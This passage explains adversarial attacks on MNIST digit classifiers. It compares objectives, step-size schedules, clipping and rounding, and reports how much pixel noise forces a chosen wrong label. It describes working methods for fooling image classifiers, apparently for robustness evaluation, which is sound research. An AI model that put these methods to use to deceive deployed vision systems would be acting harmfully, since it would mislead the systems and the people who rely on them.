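The first entry in f is the gap between the target's score and the highest score among the other digits. For the invented 3, with 7 as the target, this gap starts at the margin of 4. If the score for 8 rises above the score for 3 during the search, f uses the gap between 7 and 8 instead. This keeps the attack from changing the label from 3 to a digit other than 7.

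The confidence parameter κ sets how far the target label must lead the most probable other label before f stops falling. With κ = 0, f reaches its minimum of zero as soon as the two are equally probable, and after that only a reduction in noise can lower the total. With κ = 2, f keeps falling until the target is about 7.4 times as probable as the other label. Carlini and Wagner used κ = 0 for their main attacks and higher values to make noise that also fools other networks.

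In this formula c multiplies f rather than the noise, so a large c gives more weight to reaching the label and a small c gives more weight to staying close to the original. They used a binary search to find the smallest c that produced the target label. The resulting noise was within 5 percent of that from the best possible c in 70 percent of cases, and within 30 percent in 98 percent. To compare different choices of f, they ran 20 rounds of this search with 10,000 gradient steps in each, a total of 200,000 steps for one image and target, compared with 40 for a single run of PGD.

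### Why did cross-entropy do badly?

Carlini and Wagner compared seven choices of f on MNIST. With randomly chosen targets, cross-entropy always produced the chosen label, but the noise was about 25 percent larger on average than with the logit gap. Three other choices, all based on the softmax probabilities, succeeded on only about half of the images, so these results don't support Carlini and Wagner's description of cross-entropy as the worst of the seven.

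They attribute this to using one value of c for the whole search. As the image changes from the original to the altered version, the target's probability follows an S-shaped curve, so it hardly changes at first. They report an average gradient of about 2⁻²⁰ near the original image and 2⁻¹ near the altered one. A value of c large enough to get the search moving is far too large later on, when it makes the search push the image towards the target and do little to limit the noise.

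This argument applies to objectives that use the probability p_t itself, but not to the usual cross-entropy loss. That loss falls at a rate of 1 − p_t as the target's logit rises, so it is steepest at the start of a targeted attack, when p_t is small.

How the loss behaves at the end of the search may matter more. Suppose the margin is exactly linear and the only two labels are 3 and 7. With the logit gap and κ = 0, raising c adds noise until the two logits are equal, and raising it further changes nothing, so any sufficiently large c gives the smallest noise. With the cross-entropy loss, the slope at that point is still half its maximum and never reaches zero, so a larger c keeps adding noise after the label has changed. To get the smallest noise, the attacker then has to find exactly the right c, which is harder in a real network, where the result can jump as c changes.

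A fixed budget removes c and so avoids this difficulty. Mądry and colleagues ran untargeted PGD on their resistant MNIST network, using either cross-entropy or the logit gap as the objective. The network still classified 93.2 percent of images correctly with cross-entropy and 94.0 percent with the logit gap, so cross-entropy gave a slightly stronger attack. The sign step also makes the size of the gradient irrelevant, unless the computer rounds the gradient to zero.

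This rounding occurred when Carlini and Wagner attacked networks trained by defensive distillation, which made the logits roughly 80 times larger than usual. The softmax gave the wrong labels probabilities so small that 32-bit arithmetic rounded them to zero, and the gradient vanished. L-BFGS stopped without finding any noise, but it succeeded once they replaced cross-entropy with an objective based on logits. The pseudocode above avoids this failure by computing the loss directly from the logits.

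### The smallest noise in the maximum norm

For the maximum norm, Carlini and Wagner could not just replace ‖δ‖² with the largest pixel change, because the gradient of that term acts only on the pixel that has changed most. If one pixel has changed by 0.50 and another by 0.49, a step reduces the first but does not stop the second from growing. The next step may do the reverse, and the search swings back and forth without making progress.

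They replaced the largest change with a penalty on every pixel whose change exceeds a threshold τ:

c · f(x + δ) + Σ max(|δᵢ| − τ, 0)

The threshold τ starts at 1. If the search finds noise that produces the target label with every change below τ, the program multiplies τ by 0.9 and searches again from that noise. It stops when it can no longer meet the threshold. Twenty-two reductions would bring τ just below 0.1. Within each round, c starts very low and doubles until the attack succeeds or c reaches a preset maximum. On MNIST with random targets, this procedure needed about a sixth less noise than the iterative sign method.

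### Smallest noise or fixed budget?

A search for the smallest noise gives a noise size for each image and target, and from these sizes one can count how many images would be given the chosen label at any budget. A fixed-budget attack gives only success or failure at one value of ε, but it takes much less computation and suits a defender who has already decided how much noise a network should withstand. It also tends to use more of the budget than it needs, which can make the noise more visible.

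An attacker can still estimate the smallest noise with a fixed-budget attack by repeating it with different budgets. If ε starts between 0 and 1, halving the interval eight times narrows it to a width of 1/256, about one grey level. Carlini and Wagner also searched over ε when they compared the sign methods with their own. In principle, noise that works within one budget also works within any larger one, but a run of PGD may succeed at ε = 0.20 and fail at ε = 0.21 because it took a different path.

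Neither kind of attack can show that an image is safe, because noise that works may exist even if the attack doesn't find it. When an attack does succeed, the size of the noise it finds is only an upper bound on the smallest size that would work.

### Changing a few pixels completely

*The Limitations of Deep Learning in Adversarial Settings* (Papernot, McDaniel and colleagues, 2016) describes an attack that limits the number of changed pixels (L0). The program computes how each of the ten outputs responds to each pixel and arranges the results in a "saliency map". It then picks two pixels that together raise the target's output and lower the sum of the others, sets both to full ink, and repeats. It works in pairs because few single pixels have both effects, but one pixel can make up for a small shortfall in the other. An MNIST image has about 307,000 pairs to compare. The attack reached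 the chosen label in 97.1 percent of cases and changed 4 percent of the pixels on average, or about 32 of the 784.

### Attacks that tune themselves

PGD requires the attacker to choose a step size, and a poor choice can make a weak network look strong. *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks* (Croce and Hein, 2020) reports that with a fixed step size, the loss usually stops improving after a few steps, even if the program takes many more. The paper's Auto-PGD starts with a step size of 2ε, large enough to cross the whole allowed region, and checks progress at set points. In a run of 100 steps, the first two checks come after steps 22 and 41. If fewer than three quarters of the steps since the last check improved the objective, the program halves the step size and returns to the best image found so far. It also halves the step size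 if the best result has not improved since the last check and the step size was not halved at that check. Each move also includes a quarter of the previous one, which keeps the search from changing direction too abruptly.

They also replaced the cross-entropy loss. Multiplying all the logits by 100 does not change any label, but it can hide the gradient from an untargeted attack. In the running example, the logits of 3 and 7 would become 900 and 500. The probability of 3 would then be so close to 1 that the computer stores it as exactly 1, and the gradient of the loss for the true label would be zero. Their targeted loss, which the attack tries to raise, is a ratio:

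(z_t − z_y) / (z₍₁₎ − (z₍₃₎ + z₍₄₎)/2)

where z₍₁₎, z₍₃₎ and z₍₄₎ are the largest, third-largest and fourth-largest logits. For the 3 in the example the value is (5 − 9)/9, or −0.44, and it remains −0.44 when all the logits are 100 times larger. The ratio compares the target only with the true label, so a run aimed at 7 can end at 8.

The choice of loss mattered more than the step size. Across 43 networks trained to resist noise, the best version of ordinary PGD with cross-entropy left an average of 54.8 percent of images correctly classified. Setting the step size automatically lowered this to 54.0 percent, replacing cross-entropy with an untargeted version of the ratio lowered it to 50.5 percent, and doing both lowered it to 48.5 percent. The slight advantage of cross-entropy on Mądry and colleagues' MNIST network is therefore not typical.

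Croce and Hein combined Auto-PGD with two existing attacks, one of which uses no gradients, in a package called AutoAttack. It targets nine wrong labels in turn, which covers every wrong label on MNIST, and counts any error as a success. They proposed it as a minimum test for new defences, and RobustBench, a widely used ranking of attack-resistant networks, adopted it.

Scionis, Melis and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial Frontiers*, object that AutoAttack tests only one budget at a time, although which of two networks is more robust can depend on the budget. They propose replacing it with a set of smallest-noise attacks. One is a version of Auto-PGD that shrinks its budget after each success and enlarges it after each failure, so the attacker doesn't have to repeat the attack at different values of ε. They divided 12,000 passes through the network among the attacks that had worked best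 on 17 other networks. For noise limited in the maximum norm, the set matched or beat AutoAttack on 10 of 13 new networks in a comparison covering a range of budgets. All of these networks classify photographs.

Of those 12,000 passes, 8,700 went to extra random starts and only 100 to runs aimed at a particular label. Even the targeted runs were scored as successful if they produced any wrong label. When any wrong label would do, new starting points were a better use of computing time than new targets. But an attacker who needs the network to classify a digit as 7 has to target that label, and targeted PGD with several random starts remains a simple way to look for the noise.

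## What does the clipping step do?

Each PGD step ends with two clips. The budget clip keeps each pixel within ε of its original value, and the range clip keeps it between 0 and 1. They are easy to confuse because formulas and programs often combine them.

### One interval for each pixel

Under both limits, a pixel that starts at x can take any value from max(0, x − ε) to min(1, x + ε). The table shows this range for ε = 0.3.

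| Original value | Budget alone | Budget and valid range | Width |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (blank) | −0.3 to 0.3 | 0 to 0.3 | 0.3 |
| 0.1 | −0.2 to 0.4 | 0 to 0.4 | 0.4 |
| 0.5 | 0.2 to 0.8 | 0.2 to 0.8 | 0.6 |
| 0.9 | 0.6 to 1.2 | 0.6 to 1 | 0.4 |
| 1 (full ink) | 0.7 to 1.3 | 0.7 to 1 | 0.3 |

Kurakin and colleagues write both limits as a single formula on the scale from 0 to 255. For an original pixel X and a proposed new value X′, it is

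min(255, X + ε, max(0, X − ε, X′))

The inner maximum raises a value that is too low, and the outer minimum lowers one that is too high.

A program can also apply the two clips one after the other. *Optimization and Optimizers for Adversarial Robustness* (Liang, Liang and colleagues, 2023) proved that the order makes no difference under the maximum norm. Each pixel has its own budget interval and range interval, and these always overlap because both contain the original value. Suppose a step would take a pixel from its original value of 0.9 to 1.4, with a budget of 0.3. The budget clip lowers it to 1.2, and the range clip then lowers it to 1. In the other order, the range clip lowers it to 1, and the budget clip leaves it there.

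### What the clip removes on a digit

The range clip has a large effect on MNIST because most pixels are already at one end of the range. *Ensemble Adversarial Training* reports that in an average MNIST image, over 80 percent of the pixels are exactly 0 or 1, and only 6 percent lie between 0.2 and 0.8. If the attack pushes a pixel that starts at 0 or 1 out of the range, the clip returns it to its original value, so that pixel contributes nothing to the attack.

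In the earlier linear example, with 784 weight differences of size 0.02, noise of 0.1 lowered a margin of 1 by 1.57. Now suppose that every pixel is at 0 or 1, and that clipping cancels half of the desired changes because they would push pixels outside this range. Only 392 pixels can still change, so the margin falls by 392 × 0.1 × 0.02 = 0.78 to 0.22, and the attack fails because the margin is still positive. To succeed, the attacker needs an ε of 1 / (392 × 0.02), or about 0.128, compared with 0.064 without clipping.

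Clipping weakens the attack less when 80 percent of the pixels are at the ends of the allowed range and the rest can move either way. Six pixels in ten can then help the attack, so the margin falls by 0.94 at ε = 0.1, and the attack needs an ε of about 0.106 to succeed.

The assumption that half of these changes are impossible is only for illustration. A pixel that cannot move in the desired direction already favours the target as much as the range allows. For example, where ink would count towards the 3, a blank pixel has no ink to remove. The number of such pixels varies between images, so after clipping, the same noise lowers the margin more for some 3s than for others.

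Against a linear classifier, the best noise still moves each pixel as far as it can go in the helpful direction, and one sign step followed by one clip produces it. The largest fall in the margin is now |v₁|r₁ + |v₂|r₂ + … + |v₇₈₄|r₇₈₄, where vᵢ is the weight difference at pixel i and rᵢ is the room that pixel has in the helpful direction, up to ε. As ε increases, rᵢ stops growing once the pixel reaches 0 or 1, so dividing the margin by the sum of the |vᵢ| no longer gives the smallest successful ε. The attack in *Minimally distorted Adversarial Examples with a Fast Adaptive Boundary Attack* (2019) accounts for this limit by finding the closest point on a linear boundary that is also a valid image. If no valid image lies on that boundary, the attack moves to the corner of the pixel range nearest the boundary.

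The clip also shrinks the set of allowed images. *On the Sensitivity of Adversarial Robustness to Input Data Distributions* (2019) notes that the volume of this set can differ between two images by a factor of up to 2 to the power of the number of pixels, which is 2⁷⁸⁴ for MNIST. The volume is largest for an image with every pixel at least ε from both 0 and 1, and smallest for one with every pixel at 0 or 1. But volume is a poor guide to how much the clip hinders an attack. In the linear example, a reduction of this size only doubled the ε that the attacker needed.

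### Noise measured in L2 or L1

An L2 limit applies to the noise as a whole rather than giving each pixel its own interval, so a large change to one pixel leaves less room for changes to the others. If the L2 norm of the noise exceeds ε, the program multiplies every change by the same factor to reduce the norm to ε. It also has to clip the pixels to the valid range, and with an L2 limit the order of these two steps affects the result.

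Suppose one pixel is at 0.9 and another is blank, the L2 budget is 0.5, and a step would add 0.6 to the first pixel and 0.8 to the second. The last column of the table gives the straight-line distance between these changes and the ones the program makes.

| Procedure | Change to the pixel at 0.9 | Change to the blank pixel | Length of the noise | Distance from the desired changes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
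| Shorten, then clip | 0.10 | 0.40 | 0.41 | 0.64 |
| Clip, then shorten | 0.06 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.62 |
| Nearest allowed image | 0.10 | 0.49 | 0.50 | 0.59 |

Clipping first and shortening first both keep the image within both limits. Clipping can only reduce a change, because the original pixel was already in the range, and shortening the noise moves every pixel back towards its valid original value. But neither order gives the nearest allowed image here, and shortening first leaves part of the budget unused. Liang and colleagues observed that clipping first usually comes much closer to the nearest image, and AutoAttack clips first.

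Earlier L1 attacks brought the noise within the budget and then clipped the pixels. Croce and Hein (2021) showed in *Mind the Box* that this approximation weakens the attack, because it often leaves some of the budget unused and puts part of the allowed set out of reach. They derived an exact method that takes essentially no longer to compute. In tests on small colour photographs with an L1 budget of 12, the exact method strengthened the attacks in almost every comparison.

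The valid range also changes which L1 noise works best. No pixel can change by more than 1, so using up a budget of 12 takes at least 12 pixels. Without this limit, the best noise against a linear classifier would put the whole budget into one pixel, the one with the largest weight difference.

### After every step or once at the end?

An attack with several steps can clip the image after each step or only after the last. *A New Family of Neural Networks Provably Resistant to Adversarial Attacks* (Agrawal, de Alfaro and Helmbold, 2019) describes an iterative attack on MNIST that takes M steps of size ε/M and clips to the valid range after each one. It doesn't need a separate clip to stay within the budget, because M steps of that size cannot move a pixel by more than ε. *Fooling Neural Networks using Adversarial Image Perturbations* (Ramé, 2018), a student thesis, describes a variant with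 the same step size that clips to the valid range once, at the end.

Against a linear classifier, clipping after every step and clipping only at the end give the same image, since each pixel moves in the same direction at every step. In a deep network, the gradient can change sign between steps. Suppose the program changes a blank pixel in ten steps of 0.01, and the gradient points toward less ink for the first six steps and more ink for the last four. If the program clips after every step, the pixel stays at 0 for six steps and then rises to 0.04. If it clips only at the end, the pixel falls to −0.06 and rises to −0.02 before being clipped to 0, so the last four steps have no effect. Most of the gradients are also computed on images with negative values at some pixels, which the attacker could never submit.

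PGD usually takes larger steps than ε/M, so it needs the budget clip as well. With the earlier MNIST settings, 40 steps of 0.01 could move a pixel by 0.4, but the budget is only 0.3. If the program clipped only at the end, it could produce an image it had never tested, and the network might not give that image the target label. If the program clips after every step, every image it tests is within the limits, so it can stop at the first one that the network gives the target label.

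Clipping also affects the random start. The earlier pseudocode adds a random number between −ε and ε to each pixel and then clips, so a blank pixel starts at exactly 0 about half the time. Agrawal and colleagues instead choose the start evenly from the allowed set. Both methods keep the start within the limits, but a blank pixel starts at ε/2 on average with their method and ε/4 with the pseudocode.

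### Three ways to keep pixels in the range

The sign step in PGD depends only on the current gradient, so clipping does not interfere with it. Carlini and Wagner wanted to use Adam, an optimizer that adapts its steps using past gradients. Adam has no built-in way to keep pixel values in the allowed range, so they compared three ways of enforcing it.

The simplest way to keep pixel values in range is to clip the image after every step, which is called projected gradient descent. This can go wrong with an optimizer that has momentum, where each step includes part of the previous ones. If several steps in a row have pushed a pixel past 1, clipping resets the pixel to 1 but doesn't reset the momentum. The pixel may then stay at 1 for a while after the gradient has reversed.

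Another option is to let the pixel variables take any value and clip only the copy that goes into the network. The objective then contains f(min(max(x + δ, 0), 1)) in place of f(x + δ). If a variable falls from 1.2 to 1.19, the network still receives 1. The gradient of f at that pixel is therefore zero, so it cannot guide the search toward less ink there, even if less ink would help.

The third method replaces each pixel with a formula that cannot leave the range:

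x′ᵢ = (tanh(wᵢ) + 1) / 2

The function tanh always lies between −1 and 1, so the attacker can search over wᵢ without limits. Carlini and Wagner describe this as a smooth form of clipping that avoids getting stuck. The search can still be slow near the ends of the range, because x′ changes with w at a rate of 2x′(1 − x′). That rate is 0.5 for a mid-grey pixel but only about 0.002 for a pixel at 0.001. An MNIST pixel at exactly 0 would need an infinitely negative w, so Carlini and Wagner adjust the scaling slightly.

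They tested the three methods on 1,000 MNIST attacks. The table gives the average L2 norm of the noise when the logit gap is the objective. Every attack succeeded.

| Method | Easiest target | Random target | Hardest target |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clip the image | 1.95 | 3.41 | 5.89 |
| Clip inside the objective | 2.18 | 4.11 | 7.50 |
| Use tanh | 1.94 | 3.47 | 6.03 |

Clipping inside the objective needed 12 to 27 percent more noise than the best method. The other two methods, clipping the image and using tanh, were within 3 percent of each other, so the expected trouble with clipping the image did not appear here, even with Adam. Carlini and Wagner still chose tanh for their L2 attack.

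The method mattered more with weaker objectives. With an objective based on softmax probabilities, attacks with random targets succeeded 44 percent of the time with tanh, 63 percent with clipping inside the objective and 74 percent with clipping the image. But the average L2 norm of the noise in successful attacks also rose, from 3.2 to 9.0 to 15.1. A norm of 15.1 is a root-mean-square change of more than half the valid range per pixel, so many of the extra successes are hardly small changes to a digit.

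Ramé noticed that Carlini and Wagner's printed formula for the maximum norm leaves out the limit on pixel values, although their code enforces it with tanh. When Ramé used the printed formula to make the network classify an MNIST 7 as a 2, the pixel values ranged from −0.284 up to 2.013, about twice full ink.

Ramé's corrected version used tanh and gave pixels between 0.479 and 0.889. These values are all valid, but a 7 on a blank background should have many pixels near 0. Putting the original pixel values 0 and 1 into the formula in place of w gives 0.50 and 0.88, so the search probably started from a washed-out grey copy of the 7. To start from the original image x, a program first has to compute w = artanh(2x − 1). The range limit does not prevent this kind of mistake, because a valid image can still be far from the original.

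### Rounding to 256 grey levels

An attack computes pixels as decimal numbers, but an image file usually stores each one as a whole number from 0 to 255. Rounding moves a pixel by at most half a grey level, or about 0.002. In the linear example, this could raise the margin by up to 0.03 if every rounding error worked against the attacker. If the errors were unrelated to the weights, the typical effect would be only about 0.0006. Rounding therefore matters mainly when the altered image lies just past the boundary between two labels.

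In *Taking Care of The Discretization Problem* (2019), Bu, Duan and colleagues measured the effect on 20 published tools. For 14 of them, some attacks that had succeeded no longer did. The table shows five of the tools. They attacked different networks, so success rates can be compared only within a row.

| Tool | Images | Success before rounding | Success after rounding |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fast gradient sign method, ε = 0.3 | 10,000 MNIST digits | 98.61% | 98.58% |
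| MIPVerify | 100 MNIST digits | 42% | 0% |
| Iterative method of Kurakin and colleagues | 100 photographs | 100% | 100% |
| L-BFGS | 100 photographs | 100% | 77% |
| Carlini and Wagner's L2 attack | 100 photographs | 100% | 10% |

The iterative method changes pixels by whole grey levels, so its images need no rounding. The two tools with the largest losses look for the smallest noise that works. MIPVerify, a verification program, searches for the exact minimum, which leaves the image at the classifier's decision boundary.

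Carlini and Wagner counted an attack as successful only if it still worked after rounding. When rounding undid an attack, they repaired it by changing one pixel at a time to another whole-number value, which never failed in their tests. The fall to 10 percent presumably shows what happens without the repair.

Rounding can also push a pixel's change slightly over the budget. An ε of 0.3 is 76.5 grey levels, so a pixel that moves by the full amount may end up 77 levels from its original value. Bu and colleagues reran the fast gradient sign method with an ε of exactly 76 levels. Rounding then made none of the successful attacks fail, and the success rate was 98.55 percent, almost the same as before. With other attacks, the safe order is to clip, round to a level inside the allowed interval, and then check the label.

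### Clipping the wrong quantity

A small slip in a formula can apply the clip to the step instead of the image. Carlini and Wagner print the iterative sign method this way, as do Xu, Evans and Qi (2017), in *Feature Squeezing*, whose version is

xₖ₊₁ = xₖ + Clip(α · sign(∇L(xₖ, y)))

If Clip limits the step to between −ε and ε, it has no effect, because the step size α is smaller than ε. The total noise can then exceed ε as the steps add up. Xu and colleagues instead define Clip as bringing its input to within ε of the original image. Under that definition, if a pixel is at full ink (a value of 1) and ε is 0.3, Clip changes a step of 0.01 to 0.7, and the pixel jumps to 1.7. Both papers describe the correct procedure in their text, so the mistake may be only in the printed formulas. The correct rule applies Clip to the whole expression, xₖ plus the step.

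Another mistake is to clip rescaled pixels to the wrong range. Many networks do not take pixels on a scale from 0 to 1. Bu and colleagues list networks that expect values from −0.5 to 0.5, values from −1 to 1, or grey levels with an average subtracted. On the scale from −1 to 1, a blank pixel is −1 and mid-grey is 0, so a program that clips to between 0 and 1 turns the whole blank background mid-grey, even before it adds any noise.

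The budget has to change as well, because an ε of 0.3 on the original scale is 0.6 on the scale from −1 to 1. A programmer who leaves it at 0.3 tests the network with half the intended noise and may overestimate its robustness. The order of the two clips also matters if the range is wrongly left at 0 to 1. With a budget of 0.3, the budget clip keeps a blank pixel at −1 between −1.3 and −0.7, which is entirely outside that range. The pixel ends at 0 if the range clip comes last, and at −0.7 if the budget clip does.

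To avoid these errors, the programmer can keep the image on the 0-to-1 scale and treat the rescaling as the first layer of the network. Backpropagation then carries the gradient through the rescaling, and both clips apply to the original pixels.

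## How large must the noise be to reach a chosen label?

An attacker needs noise of about 0.16 of the pixel range on average, or 41 of the 255 grey levels, to make a network trained only on unaltered digits give a randomly chosen wrong label. Carlini and Wagner measured this by searching for the smallest noise that produced the target label on the first 1,000 MNIST test images. Their network classified 99.5 percent of unaltered digits correctly.

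### Easiest, random and hardest targets

Carlini and Wagner report the average size of the noise separately for a random target, the easiest target and the hardest target. They found the easiest and hardest targets for each image by attacking all nine wrong labels. An attacker who will accept any wrong label needs only enough noise to reach the easiest target, but one who must be able to produce any label on demand has to allow for the hardest.

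The table gives the average size of the successful noise, with the success rate in brackets.

| Measure and attack | Easiest target | Random target | Hardest target |
|---|---|---|---|
| Maximum norm, Carlini and Wagner's attack | 0.13 (100%) | 0.16 (100%) | 0.23 (100%) |
| Maximum norm, iterative sign method | 0.14 (100%) | 0.19 (100%) | 0.26 (100%) |
| Maximum norm, single sign step | 0.22 (100%) | 0.26 (42%) | none (0%) |
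| L2, Carlini and Wagner's attack | 1.36 (100%) | 1.76 (100%) | 2.60 (100%) |
| L0, Carlini and Wagner's attack | 8.5 pixels (100%) | 16 pixels (100%) | 33 pixels (100%) |

The easiest target label requires noise of 33 grey levels and the hardest requires 59, an increase of more than three quarters. The gap is wider when the attacker limits the number of changed pixels. The hardest target then requires changing 33 pixels, which is almost four times as many as the easiest but only about 4 percent of the image. An L2 norm of 1.76 is a root-mean-square change of 0.06 per pixel.

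These numbers are averages, so a budget of 0.16 is too small for many images. They are also only upper bounds, because another attack may find smaller noise that works. On small colour photographs, for example, the older iterative method found smaller noise than Carlini and Wagner's attack for the easiest target, with an average of 0.0078 against 0.0092.

The L2 averages here are lower than those Carlini and Wagner give for the same objective in their comparison of ways to keep pixels in the valid range. The square roots of their averages with tanh are 1.39, 1.86 and 2.46, which are close to the averages here, so their comparison may list squared norms. If so, the 15.1 listed for one of the weaker objectives corresponds to a norm of about 3.9, and the root-mean-square change per pixel is 0.14 rather than more than half the valid range.

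### Why one step often misses the chosen label

Carlini and Wagner tried many values of ε for the single sign step, so a larger ε would not have reached the 58 percent of random targets that it missed. For every image, the step could reach at least one wrong label but not all of them.

The invented 3 with logits of 9 for class 3, 5 for class 7 and 0 for class 8 shows how this can happen. At the original image, the loss for the target 7 gives almost no weight to the logit of 8, so the step may raise that logit as a side effect. Suppose that noise of size ε changes the three logits to 9 − 40ε, 5 + 20ε and 60ε. The network then outputs 7 only when ε is between 0.067 and 0.125. With less noise it still outputs 3, and with more it outputs 8. If the logit of 8 rises faster, as 100ε, it overtakes the logit of 3 before the logit of 7 does, and no value of ε produces a 7. An untargeted attack would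 succeed in both cases with any ε above 0.067, because any wrong label counts as success.

An attack with many steps can correct this. Once 8 becomes probable, the loss for 7 depends strongly on the logit of 8, and the next step lowers that logit.

*Adversarial Examples in Deep Learning* (2018) reports results for images of a 1. An untargeted step with ε = 0.05 left the label unchanged. The same noise pattern produced a 7 at ε = 0.1 and an 8 at ε = 0.2, so an attacker who wanted a 7 would have failed at 0.2 because the noise was too large. In a test of targeted steps with ε from 0.1 to 0.4, the researchers reached 8 at 0.1, 7 at 0.15, and 2 and 3 at 0.3, but never 0, 4, 5, 6 or 9. They therefore reached four of the nine possible wrong labels, or 44 percent, which is close to Carlini and Wagner's success rate for random targets.

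When a classifier has more classes, the noise can produce more labels other than the chosen one. On ImageNet, which has a thousand classes, Carlini and Wagner's single-step attacks reached a random target only 2 percent of the time, compared with 99 percent for the iterative method.

### Which digits turn into which

Carlini and Wagner also took the first test image of each digit and altered it towards each of the other nine labels. Turning the 7 into a 6 needed the largest change, measured by either the maximum norm or the number of changed pixels. Papernot and colleagues had already shown that all 90 pairs of starting digit and target label are possible, though some need more noise than others. They used one image of each digit and put no limit on how many pixels they could change.

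*Adversarial Examples in Deep Learning* reports which labels a classifier gives to noisy digits when the attacker does not choose a target. The researchers applied one untargeted sign step with ε = 0.2 to the MNIST test images and counted the resulting labels. The table shows the results for five of the ten digits.

| Original digit | Still read correctly | Two most common wrong labels | Rarest wrong label |
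|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5.8% | 5 (69.1%), 8 (8.2%) | 9 (0.1%) |
| 1 | 0.5% | 8 (52.4%), 2 (12.3%) | 6 (0.6%) |
| 3 | 17.8% | 5 (27.2%), 2 (19.2%) | 6 (0%) |
| 7 | 11.7% | 8 (38.5%), 2 (31.4%) | 6 (0.1%) |
| 9 | 0.9% | 2 (33.6%), 7 (21.0%) | 6 (0.3%) |

If all ten digits count equally, 73 percent of the wrong labels were 8, 5 or 2, and about 1 percent were 6. The classifier gave 82 percent of the 3s a wrong label but labeled only 3.1 percent of them as 7s, so an attacker who wants a 3 to be labeled as a 7 has to aim for that label.

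How often the noise succeeds depends on which digit in a pair it starts from. It turned 21.0 percent of the 9s into 7s but only 3.9 percent of the 7s into 9s, and 69.1 percent of the 0s into 5s but only 4.7 percent of the 5s into 0s. The two directions start from different images, so they need not take the same amount of noise.

These percentages show which way the noise pushes a digit by default, not the smallest noise needed for each pair. Images of the same digit also respond differently. At ε = 0.2, the step changed the label of one image of a 1 in the researchers' examples but not of another.

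### How success grows with the budget

Researchers repeat an attack at several values of ε to find how many digits an attacker can get misclassified at each one, which an average does not show. In *Evasion Attacks*, Hummel, Skabo and Abusaqer (2026) did this with two untargeted attacks on a small convolutional network that they had trained for two passes over MNIST.

| ε | Accuracy after a single sign step | Accuracy after PGD | Gap in percentage points |
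|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 98.6% | 98.6% | 0 |
| 0.05 | 95.0% | 93.9% | 1.1 |
| 0.10 | 84.6% | 75.1% | 9.5 |
| 0.15 | 60.2% | 32.5% | 27.7 |
| 0.20 | 27.9% | 6.0% | 21.9 |
| 0.30 | 1.7% | 0.4% | 1.3 |

The accuracy under PGD falls slowly at first, then drops by 43 percentage points between budgets of 0.10 and 0.15. The two attacks differ little at small budgets, where the gradient at the original image still shows fairly well how to change each pixel. They differ most around 0.15. At 0.30, PGD was weaker than it could have been because its 20 steps of 0.01 could change a pixel by at most 0.2, but this made little difference because accuracy was already close to zero.

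The area under the curve is the average size of the smallest noise that changes an image's label, counting zero for digits that the network misreads from the start. This is because each image counts as correct, and so adds to the area, only until ε reaches the smallest noise that changes its label. Joining the PGD results with straight lines gives an area of 0.13. This matches Carlini and Wagner's average for the easiest target, although they attacked a different network with a different method.

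The curves differ somewhat between networks. In *Robust Deep Prototype Classifiers via Lipschitz Training*, Khan, Gehring and Paaßen (2026) ran 40-step PGD on MNIST at 41 budgets from 0 to 0.4. Their ordinarily trained classifiers all had close to zero accuracy by a budget of about 0.19 or 0.20, where Hummel and colleagues' network still had 6 percent accuracy.

Khan and colleagues also measured the smallest L2 noise that changed a label. With an ordinary linear last layer, the average was 0.91, a third less than Carlini and Wagner's 1.36 for the easiest target. They then replaced only the last layer with a rule that compares each image with one typical example of each digit. The average rose to 1.57, while accuracy on unaltered digits fell by less than half a percentage point.

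Accuracy on unaltered images does not reliably predict these curves. Yadav, Ghosh and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial Robustness of Kernel Machines*, found that a large modern network was more accurate than the small LeNet without noise but lost accuracy faster as ε grew. They also tested kernel machines, which classify an image by its similarity to the training images. On KMNIST, a set of handwritten Japanese characters in MNIST's format, three kernel machines kept 12.5, 16.2 and 73.4 percent accuracy at ε = 0.157. The most robust of the three was less accurate on unaltered images than most of the other models. Yadav and colleagues acknowledge that attacks designed for neural networks may make kernel machines look safer than they are, but think this unlikely.

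None of these curves shows how often an attacker gets one chosen label, but Carlini and Wagner's averages allow a rough estimate. The smallest noise that worked averaged 0.16 for a random target and 0.13 for the easiest one. If it varies between images in the same proportion for both, an attacker with a random target needs about 1.23 times as much noise for the same success rate. In Hummel and colleagues' experiment, PGD at ε = 0.15 changed the label of about two thirds of the digits that the network had classified correctly. To match that rate, an attacker would need an ε of about 0.18 for a random target and about 0.27 for the hardest one.

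### Why no classifier can withstand a budget of 0.5

Every classifier must fail if each pixel may change by 0.5. Pixel values run from 0 (blank) to 1 (fully inked), so the attacker can set every pixel to 0.5, which turns any digit into the same uniform grey image. Mądry and colleagues made this point about a 2015 paper by Shaham, Yamada and Negahban, which reported 70 percent accuracy at ε = 0.7 after testing only the single sign step.

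The classifier must give the grey image some label, and that label is wrong for every digit of another class. The most common digit in the MNIST test set is 1, with 1,135 of the 10,000 images. Therefore, no classifier can have a robust accuracy above 11.35 percent at ε = 0.5, and a classifier can reach that figure only if it labels the grey image 1.

By this argument, the attacker can always get a wrong label for almost every digit, but not necessarily a chosen one. If the network labels the grey image 8, an attacker who wants a 7 still has to search for different noise. The attacker is certain to succeed only if ε is large enough to reach some image that the network labels 7. Turning the 3 into a genuine 7 may take an ε close to 1, since the two digits usually have ink in different places.

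The limit is a useful check on published results. *Systematic Evaluation of Robustness in Fine-tuned Models* (John and Behmanush, 2026) adapted three networks trained on photographs to read MNIST and attacked them with ε from 0.001 to 0.5. The lowest accuracies it reports under PGD are 21, 32 and 70 percent, all above the highest accuracy possible at ε = 0.5. Either the attacks missed noise that exists, or ε was not measured on a pixel scale from 0 to 1. The network that kept 70 percent accuracy under PGD fell to 10 percent under the single sign step, which also suggests a problem with the PGD runs.

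When ε is below 0.5, the attacker can reduce a digit's contrast but not remove it. At ε = 0.3, at least 40 percent of the contrast between blank and fully inked pixels remains.

### Photographs and the usual budgets

Colour photographs need far less noise. Carlini and Wagner ran the same attack on CIFAR-10, a set of 32 by 32 pixel colour photographs in ten classes, and on ImageNet. The table gives the average maximum norm in grey levels. For ImageNet, they replaced the easiest target with an untargeted attack and the hardest target with the label the network considered least likely.

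| Images | Easiest target | Random target | Hardest target |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 33 | 41 | 59 |
| CIFAR-10 | 2.3 | 3.3 | 4.8 |
| ImageNet | 1.0 | 1.5 | 2.6 |

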